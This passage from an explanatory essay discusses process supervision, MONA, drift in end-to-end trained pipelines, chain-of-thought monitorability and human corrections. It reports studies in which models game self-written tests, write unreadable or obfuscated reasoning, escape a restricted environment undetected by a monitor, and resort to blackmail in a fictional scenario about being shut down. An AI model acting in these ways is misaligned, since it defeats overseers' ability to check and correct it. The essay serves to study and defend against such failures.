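where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

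#### A programmer who writes the tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. A typical problem was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, given its side lengths.

The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model rated them. A test earned 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The rater did not consider whether the tests covered every kind of case.

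The model then received the problem and its own tests, and wrote the program. The reward for this step was the share of those tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

This leaves a way to cheat. Ten tests can each be valid and correct but all use isosceles triangles, so a program that always returns "True" will pass them all.

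Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same ratings. With ordinary training, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that had made it easy to write. The model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs scored highly on them but badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA trained each step only on its own reward. The scores during training were lower, but the programs did better on the thorough tests.

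The rater judged each simple test correctly, but the set as a whole was flawed and prepared the next step poorly. A person who took over the first step and wrote ten varied tests would have had to rely on a second step trained mostly on easy ones.

The experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often the problem would arise in practice. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left it room to improve by telling it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution. They think this instruction affected how the model explored and learned.

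#### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, for example, the model could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the stored answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately.

The approval must also not depend on the action's actual results. In another experiment, each action was rated by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the outcome, and the reward hacking came back. This rules out the automatic step labels that made reward models cheap to train, because those labels also depend on outcomes.

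Training with MONA may also make a program perform worse. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

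### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, questioned whether judging steps supervises a process at all. Byrnes imagines an AI working on a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI repeatedly thinks, prints out what it plans to do next and does it, and people audit some of the printouts. Each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, so the AI might have spent its thinking time on a different plan, even though the printouts seem to show exactly what it is doing.

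Ought wants to limit this hidden thinking, both the amount of opaque computation and the intermediate results that people can't read. Holden Karnofsky's version of the method doesn't require such limits, though Byrnes at first assumed it must. The AI may brainstorm unobserved for five hours and then propose a single e-mail, as long as it has no contact with the internet or with people in the meantime. Auditors judge a sample of proposals before anyone carries them out, and training on each judgement changes only the thinking since the previous proposal. MONA later confined each training update to a single step in the same way.

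After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes accepted that judging proposals in advance solves one problem. Ordinary training would reinforce slightly harmful actions that might improve an AI's results, such as gaining influence over people, if nobody noticed them. Advance judgement removes that reward. It still teaches the AI to write proposals that look better than they are, and Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative. Karnofsky replied that this is not the kind of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

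Byrnes and Karnofsky still disagreed about the hidden thinking. An AI that earns rewards for good brainstorming also learns to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors, and Byrnes fears that it could use those skills for goals nobody intended. Karnofsky considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes feels more strongly about a second objection. He suspects that a very powerful AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. Both objections assume future systems that learn somewhat like a human brain, and Byrnes says they may not apply to language models.

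Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer has perfect foresight. Real overseers don't, so the proof doesn't address the worry that agents trained with MONA will perform worse.

An agent's hidden thinking need not prevent a person from replacing it if the program passes on only the proposal, but it makes it less likely that a person could have done the step. For example, an agent may work quickly and unreadably for five hours and produce a proposal that an auditor can judge in ten minutes but could not have written in a month.

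### Could the rater have done the step?

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways for an overseer to approve an action. She can ask whether the action would help her if she had to finish the task herself, which is very safe but restricts the AI to plans she could carry out. Or she can ask whether it looks useful assuming the AI will continue. They expect this looser standard to be right in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out.

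The stricter standard mainly helps make later steps replaceable. An overseer who approves only outputs she could work from can take over at the next step, though she might not have been able to produce those outputs herself.

A theorem in the same paper explains why. Suppose an expert accurately scores every possible action by how well things would go if she took over immediately afterwards, and the AI always picks the action with the highest score. Her own choice is among the options, so the AI's choice is at least as good. The same is true at every later step, so the AI does at least as well as the expert overall. When it does better, it has taken at least one action that she rated above the one she would have taken.

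Developers like ratings for this reason, since a model that only imitates people can't be expected to surpass them by much. But it also makes a high rating poor evidence that the rater could have done the step. The difference between judging a step and doing it matters more as the work gets harder. It hardly matters for school arithmetic, because almost any adult who can spot a wrong step can write the right one.

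However, a person doesn't have to match the machine's output to replace a step. In the literature review on iron supplements, a nurse might give top marks to a search query that contains a chemical name she has never used. If she wrote the query herself, it would be plainer and find fewer papers, but the screening step could still work with them. Her rating of the machine's query can't show whether her own is good enough, because that depends on the later steps. To find out, the designer has to give people the inputs of some highly rated steps, hide the machine's outputs, and run the rest of the pipeline on what they write.

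## What end-to-end training does to the steps

Human ratings keep a step's output close to something a person would approve, even when no person could have produced it, but training on final results doesn't. In 2022 Ought warned that optimising a whole system for one measure "messes with the meaning of the components", until nobody can interpret them in isolation.

Joint optimisation almost always helps by that one measure. The designer's original steps are among the possible settings, so the best setting will do at least as well as they do on the training data. Ought's example of a system trained this way is MuZero, a game-playing program whose internal states need not mean anything to a person.

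The same thing can happen without anyone training a neural network. An engineer who keeps rewording a pipeline's prompts to lower the share of wrong refunds is also adjusting every part to improve one number. The refund agent's tax fix came about in much the same way.

### Could a modular design sustain itself?

Ought thought that systems with clear steps might also resist the pull of end-to-end training. One component would suggest changes and give reasons, and another would check each suggestion for problems. The second component would reject a change that improved the results but made a component's role less clear. Ought admitted that this resistance is weaker than the pull of end-to-end training. It protects only one system at a time, and it assumes a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that don't. Computer vision and language processing had both started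 with structured systems, and end-to-end systems had replaced them.

One reader who replied to Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* asked why anyone maintaining a system would add such a rule, given the pressure to improve its final results. The reader expected modular systems to survive anyway, because parts are cheaper when many products share them. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements. Or it could buy a general vision network and a general movement network that use the same description of objects, and share the cost of training them with their other users.

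This seems a better reason than Ought's. It also helps people replace steps, because a vision network that serves a hundred products can't develop an encoding that only one of them can use. Many agents in 2025 were protected in a similar way, because most teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* used closed models and so couldn't train their steps together by adjusting the models' weights, though they could still tune the prompts.

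Another reader doubted that clear steps are worth protecting. They argued that as systems become more complex, the failures of a model optimised for a known outcome may be easier to predict than those of a program with thousands of lines of code. People might then do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. This is a fair point about prediction, but it doesn't help someone who has to correct a run partway through.

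### Why the meaning drifts

A small calculation with the refund agent shows how training can change what a step's output means. Suppose the shop trains the fact step and the amount step together. Let p be the price before tax. The fact step reports a price of a × p, and the amount step pays b times whatever it receives. The correct refund includes 20% tax, so training adjusts a and b to minimise

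(abp − 1.2p)².

At the start, a and b are both 1, so the fact step reports the price before tax, the amount step copies it, and refunds are too low. Training changes each number in proportion to how much that would reduce the error. Apart from a common factor, the changes are

b(1.2 − ab) for a, and a(1.2 − ab) for b.

Since a and b start out equal, they change equally, and both rise to the square root of 1.2, about 1.095. For the kettle, the fact step now outputs €54.77, which is neither the price before tax (€50) nor the price paid (€60). The amount step adds another 9.5%, and the shop correctly refunds €60. But if an employee takes over the fact step and enters €60, the shop refunds €65.73.

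The error in this calculation depends only on the product ab, not on what the first number is supposed to mean, so training treats every pair of numbers with the right product as equally good. The same is true of more complicated steps. If the first step recodes its output in any reversible way and the second step undoes the recoding, the final result and the score stay the same, so training does not penalize such a code, though it may never produce one.

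### Translating through English

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela measured this kind of drift in two small translation models. The first model translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Each model first learned its own half from translated TED talks. The researchers then trained both together on French and German captions for about 30,000 pictures. The dataset also had English captions, which they used only to check whether the first model's output was still good English.

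The first model learned by reinforcement learning. It wrote an English message m for a French sentence, and its reward was

R = log p(correct German sentence | m),

where p is the probability that the second model gave to the correct German. Messages that earned more than the expected reward became more likely. Meanwhile the second model learned to produce the right German from whatever messages it received.

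The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The joint-training scores are averages over three runs. The last two joint versions in the table used a language model trained on picture captions to check whether the English was fluent.

| Training on the captions | English message | German result |
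|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, also rewarded for matching the picture | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, also rewarded for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with all three rewards | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training the two models jointly for the German alone raised the German score by eight points and lowered the English score by 15. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the first model wrote, in English, "a old teaching black watching on the", followed by "table" six times. The second model still wrote a good German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at a table.

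Some words also acquired new meanings. In 35 captions where the human English contained "child", one trained model wrote "punk" 15 times. "Punk" never stood for a child in the training data, so the models must have developed this use together.

These scores may understate the drift, because the researchers limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Without that limit, the first model tended to repeat words without ending its message.

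The experiment tested how readable the messages were, but not whether a person could replace the first model, because Lee and colleagues never gave the trained second model a human's English caption. If a person had written "child", the second model might still have produced the right German, since it had learned real English before it learned the code. But a person replacing the second model would clearly have struggled, because she would have had to translate "punk" without knowing that it meant a child.

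### Modules that don't do their named jobs

Even if a designer names each step and fixes the order, the steps may not do what their names describe. *Neural module networks* answer questions about text or pictures by running a chain of small networks, called modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module finds the dogs in a picture, another keeps only the black ones, and a third counts both groups. The answer is "true" if the two counts are equal.

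*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether trained modules did these jobs. The researchers gave the network the correct chain of modules for each sentence but trained it only on whether the sentence was true. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected. The researchers then scored the modules from 0 to 1 on how well their selections matched the experts' boxes. The best possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that another program had proposed.

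The first network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, about as many as a similar network without modules. Its modules scored 0.11. In one case, the finding module gave meaningless values to most of the boxes, yet the counting module still produced the correct count of three.

The counting module could do this because it received the picture's visual features along with the other modules' selections. Training rewarded only the final answer, so the counting module could use this bypass and learn to do the finding and filtering itself. When the researchers replaced it with a much simpler module that received only the selections, the modules' score rose to 0.28 and accuracy fell to 69.6%.

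A second leak came from how the network represented words. The module for finding llamas was supposed to receive only the word "llamas", but the network had computed its representation of that word from the whole sentence, which also mentioned eating. The module selected no llamas, probably because it was looking for llamas that were eating. After the researchers hid the rest of the sentence, the module found the llamas. The reused cache similarly carries traces of everything an earlier agent read.

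The best version combined both changes with some early training on labelled boxes. Its modules scored 0.47, a big improvement, while accuracy fell 2.5 percentage points to 68.7%. The modules were still far from doing what their names described, especially with rare objects. The finding module scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins.

The researchers found similar problems in a network that answers questions about passages of text. In one version, the network could skip the modules and extract an answer directly. Removing this shortcut made the modules' outputs more like people's but lowered the network's answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing caused a different problem. If a question asks for the longest touchdown and no module compares lengths, the module that should find all the touchdowns has to find the longest one instead. A designer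 who leaves a necessary step out of a pipeline and then trains the pipeline end to end should expect another step to take over the missing work.

More faithful modules didn't always generalise better. On pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on new combinations of modules. On text, the researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on other kinds, including questions about minimums. Supervising the outputs of some modules, as well as the final answer, raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. So steps that keep their meaning can help a pipeline handle new cases, but they don't always.

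### Reasoning that people can no longer follow

The translation models and modules were small. A large language model might stick to ordinary language because it has read so much of it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family on school word problems. A program rewarded a model whenever its final answer was correct, whatever its written solution looked like. A small penalty discouraged the model from moving far from its original behavior.

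Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later solutions were largely unintelligible, although many of the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right could do so reliably before the training, but they became slower and less accurate as it went on. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where an overseer would be most useful.

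People given more than forty-five seconds would surely have done better. The solutions also went to a program that read only the answer, so no second model had to understand them. Still, the experiment shows that a large model can drift away from readable text despite a small penalty for doing so.

#### Rewards that spill over

A developer might try to avoid this by rewarding or penalising only the model's final output. In 2025 two pieces of research found that the model's reasoning can change anyway. One of them, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), showed that penalising a property of the output can also remove it from the reasoning text. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that its experiments covered a single task that needed little reasoning, so the model could have learned tricks specific to that task.

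The follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, used more settings and proposed two explanations. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, a model's output depends partly on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking outputs, rewarding the output also reinforces that reasoning. A summary of the paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that countermeasures made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings without making the model worse at the task.

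The second explanation applies to pipelines. If a reward for the customer's e-mail also trains the fact step, the fact step will learn to report whichever facts lead to e-mails that score well. The program can prevent this by giving each step credit only for its own output, as MONA does.

#### Are newer models harder to follow?

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how well another model could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

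In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from its tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

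If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its answer may not depend on the steps it does write, so correcting one of them may not change the answer.

AISI also tested whether models could break out of a restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which it refused to try.

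These findings don't show that training on final results caused the change, because successive models differ in many other ways. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) separates some of the causes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning text contains. But the ability to solve problems without written reasoning improved with better general training and some architectural changes. A designer could therefore avoid end-to-end training and still find that each new model relies less on its written steps.

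That is a good reason to split work into separate model calls instead of trusting the steps inside one long answer. If the program passes only the declared facts to the amount step, that step has to use them, even if the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Training agents together

Training several language-model agents together on final results would repeat the translation experiment with much larger models. The agents' messages would probably take longer to drift, since large models start with far better English and developers usually penalise them for straying from it. But the drift could be harder to notice. The small translation models produced obvious nonsense, while a large model could write a fluent message that uses the order of the facts to signal its confidence to the next agent.

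Anyone who trains agents end to end needs to test separately whether people can still explain what the messages mean and whether the next agent still works when a person writes the message. A pipeline can pass either test and fail the other. The first agent might write clear English that the second has learned to read in an unusual way. Or the second agent might handle a person's English well but also respond to a code that only the first agent uses.

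Testing whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour does not fully answer either question. The monitor may learn that certain odd phrases predict a bad action without understanding them, and the test does not require a person to write anything.

### Freezing some steps

The simplest way to keep a step's meaning is to stop training it. In the translation experiment, training only the second model kept the English as good as before and achieved about three quarters of the improvement in German that joint training did. The remaining improvement mattered little if people needed to read the English.

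Which step to freeze depends on which one a person may have to replace. If the first model is frozen, its messages stay readable, so a person can take over the second model's step. But the second model can learn to compensate for the first one's mistakes, as in sequentially trained concept bottleneck models, and may then mishandle a correct message from a person. If the second model is frozen, it can still read any human-written message it could read before, so a person can replace the first model. But the first model may learn strange messages that happen to get good results from the second.

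In the refund calculation, if the designer freezes the amount step at b = 1, training raises a to 1.2, so the fact step learns to report the price paid. If the designer freezes the fact step at a = 1 instead, training raises b to 1.2 and rebuilds the harmful tax fix. A designer should therefore check that a step is correct before freezing it, or the next step will learn to compensate for its errors.

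### Anchoring messages to human language

Lee and colleagues tried to keep the English intact with two extra rewards. A language model scored how plausible each message was as English, and another model scored how well the message matched the picture, which neither translator was given.

Fluency alone isn't enough, because a sentence can be good English and mean the wrong thing. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63, but some messages lost details. For example, the old man's black jacket became "a jacket" in the English and then in the German. Adding the picture reward raised the English score to 23.65, although the picture reward alone hardly helped the English.

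The rewards for good English also improved the German. The researchers suggest that these rewards kept the messages within a more stable range, which would make them easier for the second model to learn from. So a readable interface doesn't have to lower translation quality compared with joint training without limits. A model trained to translate directly from French to German still scored higher than any of the pairs, at 30.73.

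For refunds, a shop could use its order records in place of pictures. It could reward the fact step for reporting a price that matches the record, whatever the amount step does with it. The anchor has to check what the output means, which is easy for the price of the kettle. A summary of a customer's complaint is harder to check, and somebody would probably have to judge a sample by hand.

#### Training for readers

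Kirchner and colleagues used a different anchor, a smaller model that stands in for a human reader. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The small model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model practises two roles. In one it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the small model, and in the other for incorrect solutions that convince it.

The incorrect solutions then go into the next round of training for the small model, which becomes harder to fool. Over several rounds, the large model became more accurate, and its correct solutions became easier for people to judge. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the solutions it wrote before any of this training. But the model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

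The small model worked well with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power. A model ten times smaller made the training unstable. One as large as the model it was checking left the solutions hard for people to read, presumably because a checker that capable would accept solutions people can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also suggest separating a model's reasoning from the proof it gives to readers. In a pipeline, a step could reason in whatever way works best and then write its declared output for a person. This would ease a conflict that the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes. Process supervision may improve safety, but it may also require training a model's reasoning text, which could make that text less useful for monitoring. A designer can apply human judgement only to the declared outputs, although the spillover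 experiments suggest that this doesn't completely protect the private reasoning.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose repairing a model afterwards with an extra training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no human labels or monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and all three improved. This is promising for people who want to follow a model's reasoning, but it wouldn't necessarily restore a drifted interface. A message can be informative without meaning what a person would take it to mean, as when "punk" was very informative about the German word for "child".

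### Paraphrasing between steps

A program can also have a separate model restate every message in plain language and pass on only the restatement. If it does this during training, the agents gain nothing from codes that depend on exact wording, because restating a message changes its wording. For example, the second translator might receive "a young rebel is sitting on a rock" and have no way to learn that the rebel is a child.

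Paraphrasing can't remove a code that depends on which facts a message mentions, and it may lose a detail that the next step needs. The designer must also keep the paraphrasing model out of the joint training, or it will learn to preserve whatever helps the final score. For typed fields, the program can get the same benefit without a model by writing every value in one fixed format.

Adding paraphrases to a finished pipeline is riskier than adding them during training, because the steps may already depend on the exact wording. But it is also an easy way to test for that dependence. If people agree that the paraphrases keep the meaning and the results still get much worse, the steps were relying on something in the original wording other than its meaning.

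### Mixing in outputs from people

Training can use people's outputs as examples for the first step, which learns to write as people do, and as inputs to the second step, which learns to read what people write. Independent training of concept bottleneck models uses them in both ways, and joint training can do so for part of the data.

The refund calculation shows how much the second use can do. Suppose that in a share q of the training cases an employee enters the true price, 1.2p, instead of the fact step. The amount step then pays b × 1.2p, and training minimises

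(1 − q)(abp − 1.2p)² + q(1.2bp − 1.2p)².

The second part is zero only if b = 1, and the first part is then zero only if a = 1.2. Even a small share of entries from employees makes the fact step report the real price and the amount step copy it.

In practice, the fact step may sometimes misread an order. The amount step can then improve the final results by learning to correct the fact step's usual mistakes, but this conflicts with what it learns from the employees' entries. The result depends on the share of human entries and on whether the amount step can distinguish them from the machine's. If the formats differ, the amount step could learn to treat the two kinds of entry differently and pass every test while still correcting for the fact step's usual mistakes. The program should therefore use the same format for both in training, as it does during a run.

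A company can only do as much of this as people have time for, but it can often use records it already has. An online shop probably has records of thousands of old refunds that employees handled themselves, including the price they used and the amount they paid.

### Testing again after each round of training

None of these methods guarantees that a step keeps its meaning, and the pipeline's overall score won't reveal a problem. In the translation experiment, the German kept improving while the English quickly got much worse. A designer should therefore test the steps again after every round of training, starting early.

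Testing whether the next step can still use a person's output takes fairly little work. The designer can save what people wrote for a fixed set of inputs and give the same outputs to each new version of the pipeline. Testing whether people can still read the messages takes more work, because somebody has to read the new ones each time. But reading even a small sample would have been enough to catch "punk", which stood for "child" in 15 of 35 captions.

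If a version fails, the company can go back to the last one that passed and change the training. It shouldn't simply add the test to the training rewards, because the steps might then learn to pass the test without keeping their meaning on other inputs, and the company would have no independent check left.

A company may also be tempted to excuse a failed test when the new version makes more money. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that AI companies show outside experts the full results of such tests on models' reasoning. The experts would also run their own experiments on how the results vary with training methods and architectures, and publish their findings. The proposal includes testing whether models can communicate with each other in ways that are hard to monitor. A small shop doesn't need outside experts for its refunds, but it could at least have someone other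 than the engineer who trained the pipeline decide whether a new version passes.

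## When a person's correct output is ignored or makes the result worse

When a person replaces a step and produces a correct output, the later steps may ignore it, or they may use it and produce a worse result, often because they had adapted to the mistakes of the step the person replaced. Both can happen even in a pipeline that nobody trained end to end.

### A teddy bear with glasses

In the image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied, a language model wrote captions from a list of words without seeing the picture. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list to contain only the prominent words made the caption worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

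The language model had learned from ordinary captions, which rarely mention what the correct list described, and nobody had tuned it to account for a false "computer".

The same weakness can make the system ignore a correct word. For another picture, the list rightly included "horse" both before and after the workers checked it, but none of the candidate captions described the scene, because it was too improbable under the language model. A third picture showed a guitar, but the system's dictionary didn't contain the word "guitar", so correcting the list could not produce a good caption.

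Across 1,000 pictures, correcting the listed activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop is only seven pictures and could be chance, but removing mistakes should have raised the share. One corrected list led to the caption "A woman holding an office".

### Correcting one field out of two

Verghese and colleagues give intervention harm a formula that covers any set of corrections. Let S be the set of outputs that a person corrects, R_S the expected loss (a measure of error) after those corrections, and R_∅ the expected loss with no corrections. Then

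η(S) = R_S − R_∅.

A positive value again means harm, and everything outside S stays as the machine produced it.

Correcting only part of a step's output can make the result worse, even when correcting all of it would not. Suppose the refund agent's fact step reports the price and whether that price includes tax. For the kettle, it should report €60 and "yes", but it reports €50 and "no". The amount step adds 20% tax when the answer is "no", so the shop correctly refunds €60. If a person corrects only the price, the refund rises to €72. If they also correct the tax answer, it returns to €60.

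| What the employee corrects | Price | Includes tax? | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €50 | No | €60 |
| Only the price | €60 | No | €72 |
| Only the tax field | €50 | Yes | €50 |
| Both | €60 | Yes | €60 |

An employee who fixes only the wrong price and moves on has made the refund worse. Partial corrections like this are normal in concept bottleneck models, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and nobody will check them all.

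### Why clean concepts don't prevent harm

Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction can do any amount of harm even if a model almost perfectly meets Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage. In such a model, the unlabelled information covers nearly everything useful that the concepts leave out (sufficiency), and each concept's contribution is exactly in the value that a person changes (localisation).

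Their proof uses an example that can be restated in terms of refunds. A returned parcel may contain a €1 filter, a €60 kettle, both or neither, all equally likely. The first step reports whether there is a filter, and is wrong 1% of the time. It also passes on an unlabelled number, which is 0 if the answer for the kettle is the same as the reported answer for the filter, and 1 if it is different. The second step uses the report and the number to work out what is in the parcel, then adds up the prices.

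Suppose a parcel contains only a kettle, and the first step wrongly reports a filter as well. The answers for the filter and the kettle are both "yes", so the unlabelled number is 0. The second step refunds €61, which is €1 too much. An employee looks in the parcel and changes the filter field to "no". The number is still 0, so the second step treats the kettle as missing too and refunds nothing.

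Corrections raise the expected squared error from 0.01 × 1², or 0.01, to 0.01 × 60², or 36, and the harm would grow without limit as the kettle became more expensive. Yet localisation holds exactly, and the unlabelled number provides all but about 0.08 of the one bit needed to tell whether there is a kettle. A more accurate first step would reduce that gap.

The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but a trained network might never develop such an awkward code. Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-wrote the later paper, had suggested that networks tend to learn simpler solutions if their training includes corrected cases. Espinosa Zarlenga had also pointed out that no property of the concepts alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the step that reads them.

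### Training a model to accept corrections

One remedy is to include corrections in training. Espinosa Zarlenga's version replaces all predicted concepts with the true ones and adds the resulting error in the answer to the usual training loss. Verghese and colleagues call the added term L_int. Independent training is the extreme case, in which the second step learns only from true concepts.

This kind of training can make even an ordinary network correctable. Espinosa Zarlenga took a network that was not trained to predict concepts, chose 22 of its internal values, and overwrote them with true bird concepts during training. Afterwards, correcting those values improved the network's answers. The values also came to track the concepts. On average, a picture with a given concept had a higher value than a picture without it about 81% of the time.

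Earlier methods corrected random concepts during training. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) instead simulated a series of corrections for each example and penalised a wrong answer more heavily after the corrections than before. The model also learned which concept to ask a person about next.

L_int considers only the case in which everything is correct, so it would find nothing wrong with the two-field refund example. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second loss, which penalises each single correction that makes the answer worse:

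L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S).

Here ℓ_S is the loss on one example when the concepts in S are correct, and i is one more concept to correct. Training repeatedly picks a random set S and a random i. The penalty is the amount by which correcting i raises the loss, or zero if the loss doesn't rise. In the refund example, correcting only the price moves the refund from €60 to €72, so the penalty would apply.

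Training could reduce the penalty by changing the model's concept predictions until the corrections no longer triggered it. To prevent this, L_mono adjusts only the unlabelled numbers and the part that computes the answer.

#### The results on birds

Verghese and colleagues tested both losses on photographs of 200 bird species. They chose 80 sets of 50 concepts and trained three models on each set. Every model had 32 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

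Correcting all 50 concepts made models trained without the L_int or L_mono loss slightly worse on average. With L_int, correcting all 50 helped, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding L_mono cut this to 51.4%. Accuracy without corrections was about 78% under all three kinds of training.

The 91.2% figure counts any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. For models trained with L_int alone, the largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054, which is like lowering the probability that the model gives the right species from 50% to 49.7%. With L_mono, it was 0.0004. These losses are averaged over 2,374 test pictures, so a correction that is harmless on average can still make the model's answer much worse for an individual picture.

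A person's correct output did more harm when the 50 concepts left more about the species unexplained. A designer can therefore reduce the harm by declaring more of what the next step needs, as well as by changing the training. L_int also made the concept predictions somewhat less accurate, and adding L_mono restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Both losses require the true concepts for every training example and access to the model's training. A company that builds its agent on a closed model therefore can't use them, though it can still test for the harm they are meant to prevent. Training with L_mono also applies corrections in random order, whereas a person will probably start with the mistakes that are easiest to see.

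### Editing a model's written reasoning

The more common worry is that a language model will ignore a correction to its written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models depend on this reasoning by editing it or cutting it short and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on that text.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) later found a problem with handwritten edits. The study used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a manager is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

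Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. All three kinds had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers also let the model continue from the same point many times and picked a continuation that expressed the desired thought. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and for some kinds of thought they eliminated blackmail entirely.

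Handwritten sentences influenced the text right after them. In the blackmail scenario, they shifted the immediate plan 64.7% of the time, nearly as often as the model's own sentences (67.4%). But the final decision changed much less, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit. An overseer who reads only the few lines after her correction could easily think it had worked.

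Deleting a sentence can fail in a similar way, because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four interventions, but removing them hardly affected the model's decision. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. So an overseer who deletes "my survival takes precedence" may remove the most disturbing line but leave the blackmail plan intact.

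*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that when a model writes a new sentence to replace an earlier one, it often repeats the original idea, especially where the preceding text leaves little choice. A test should therefore count only samples whose meaning differs from the original. Otherwise it may overestimate the importance of sentences that keep recurring in similar form.

Sometimes no single sentence is responsible for the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added this reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint, and the model became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer. A person who corrected one sentence would leave the bias in the others.

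These results are a problem when a person replaces a step, because a sentence written by a person is the kind of text that had little effect. Choosing among the model's own samples works better, but then the person depends on the model to generate the right step. Ending the model's turn at that step and giving the person's output to a new call is safer, because the new call has no earlier reasoning to return to.

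### Do models notice text they did not write?

Developers can write part of a model's turn and have the model continue from there, which is called *prefilling*. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice. The researchers asked harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then prefilled the model's turn with text that argued for the other option.

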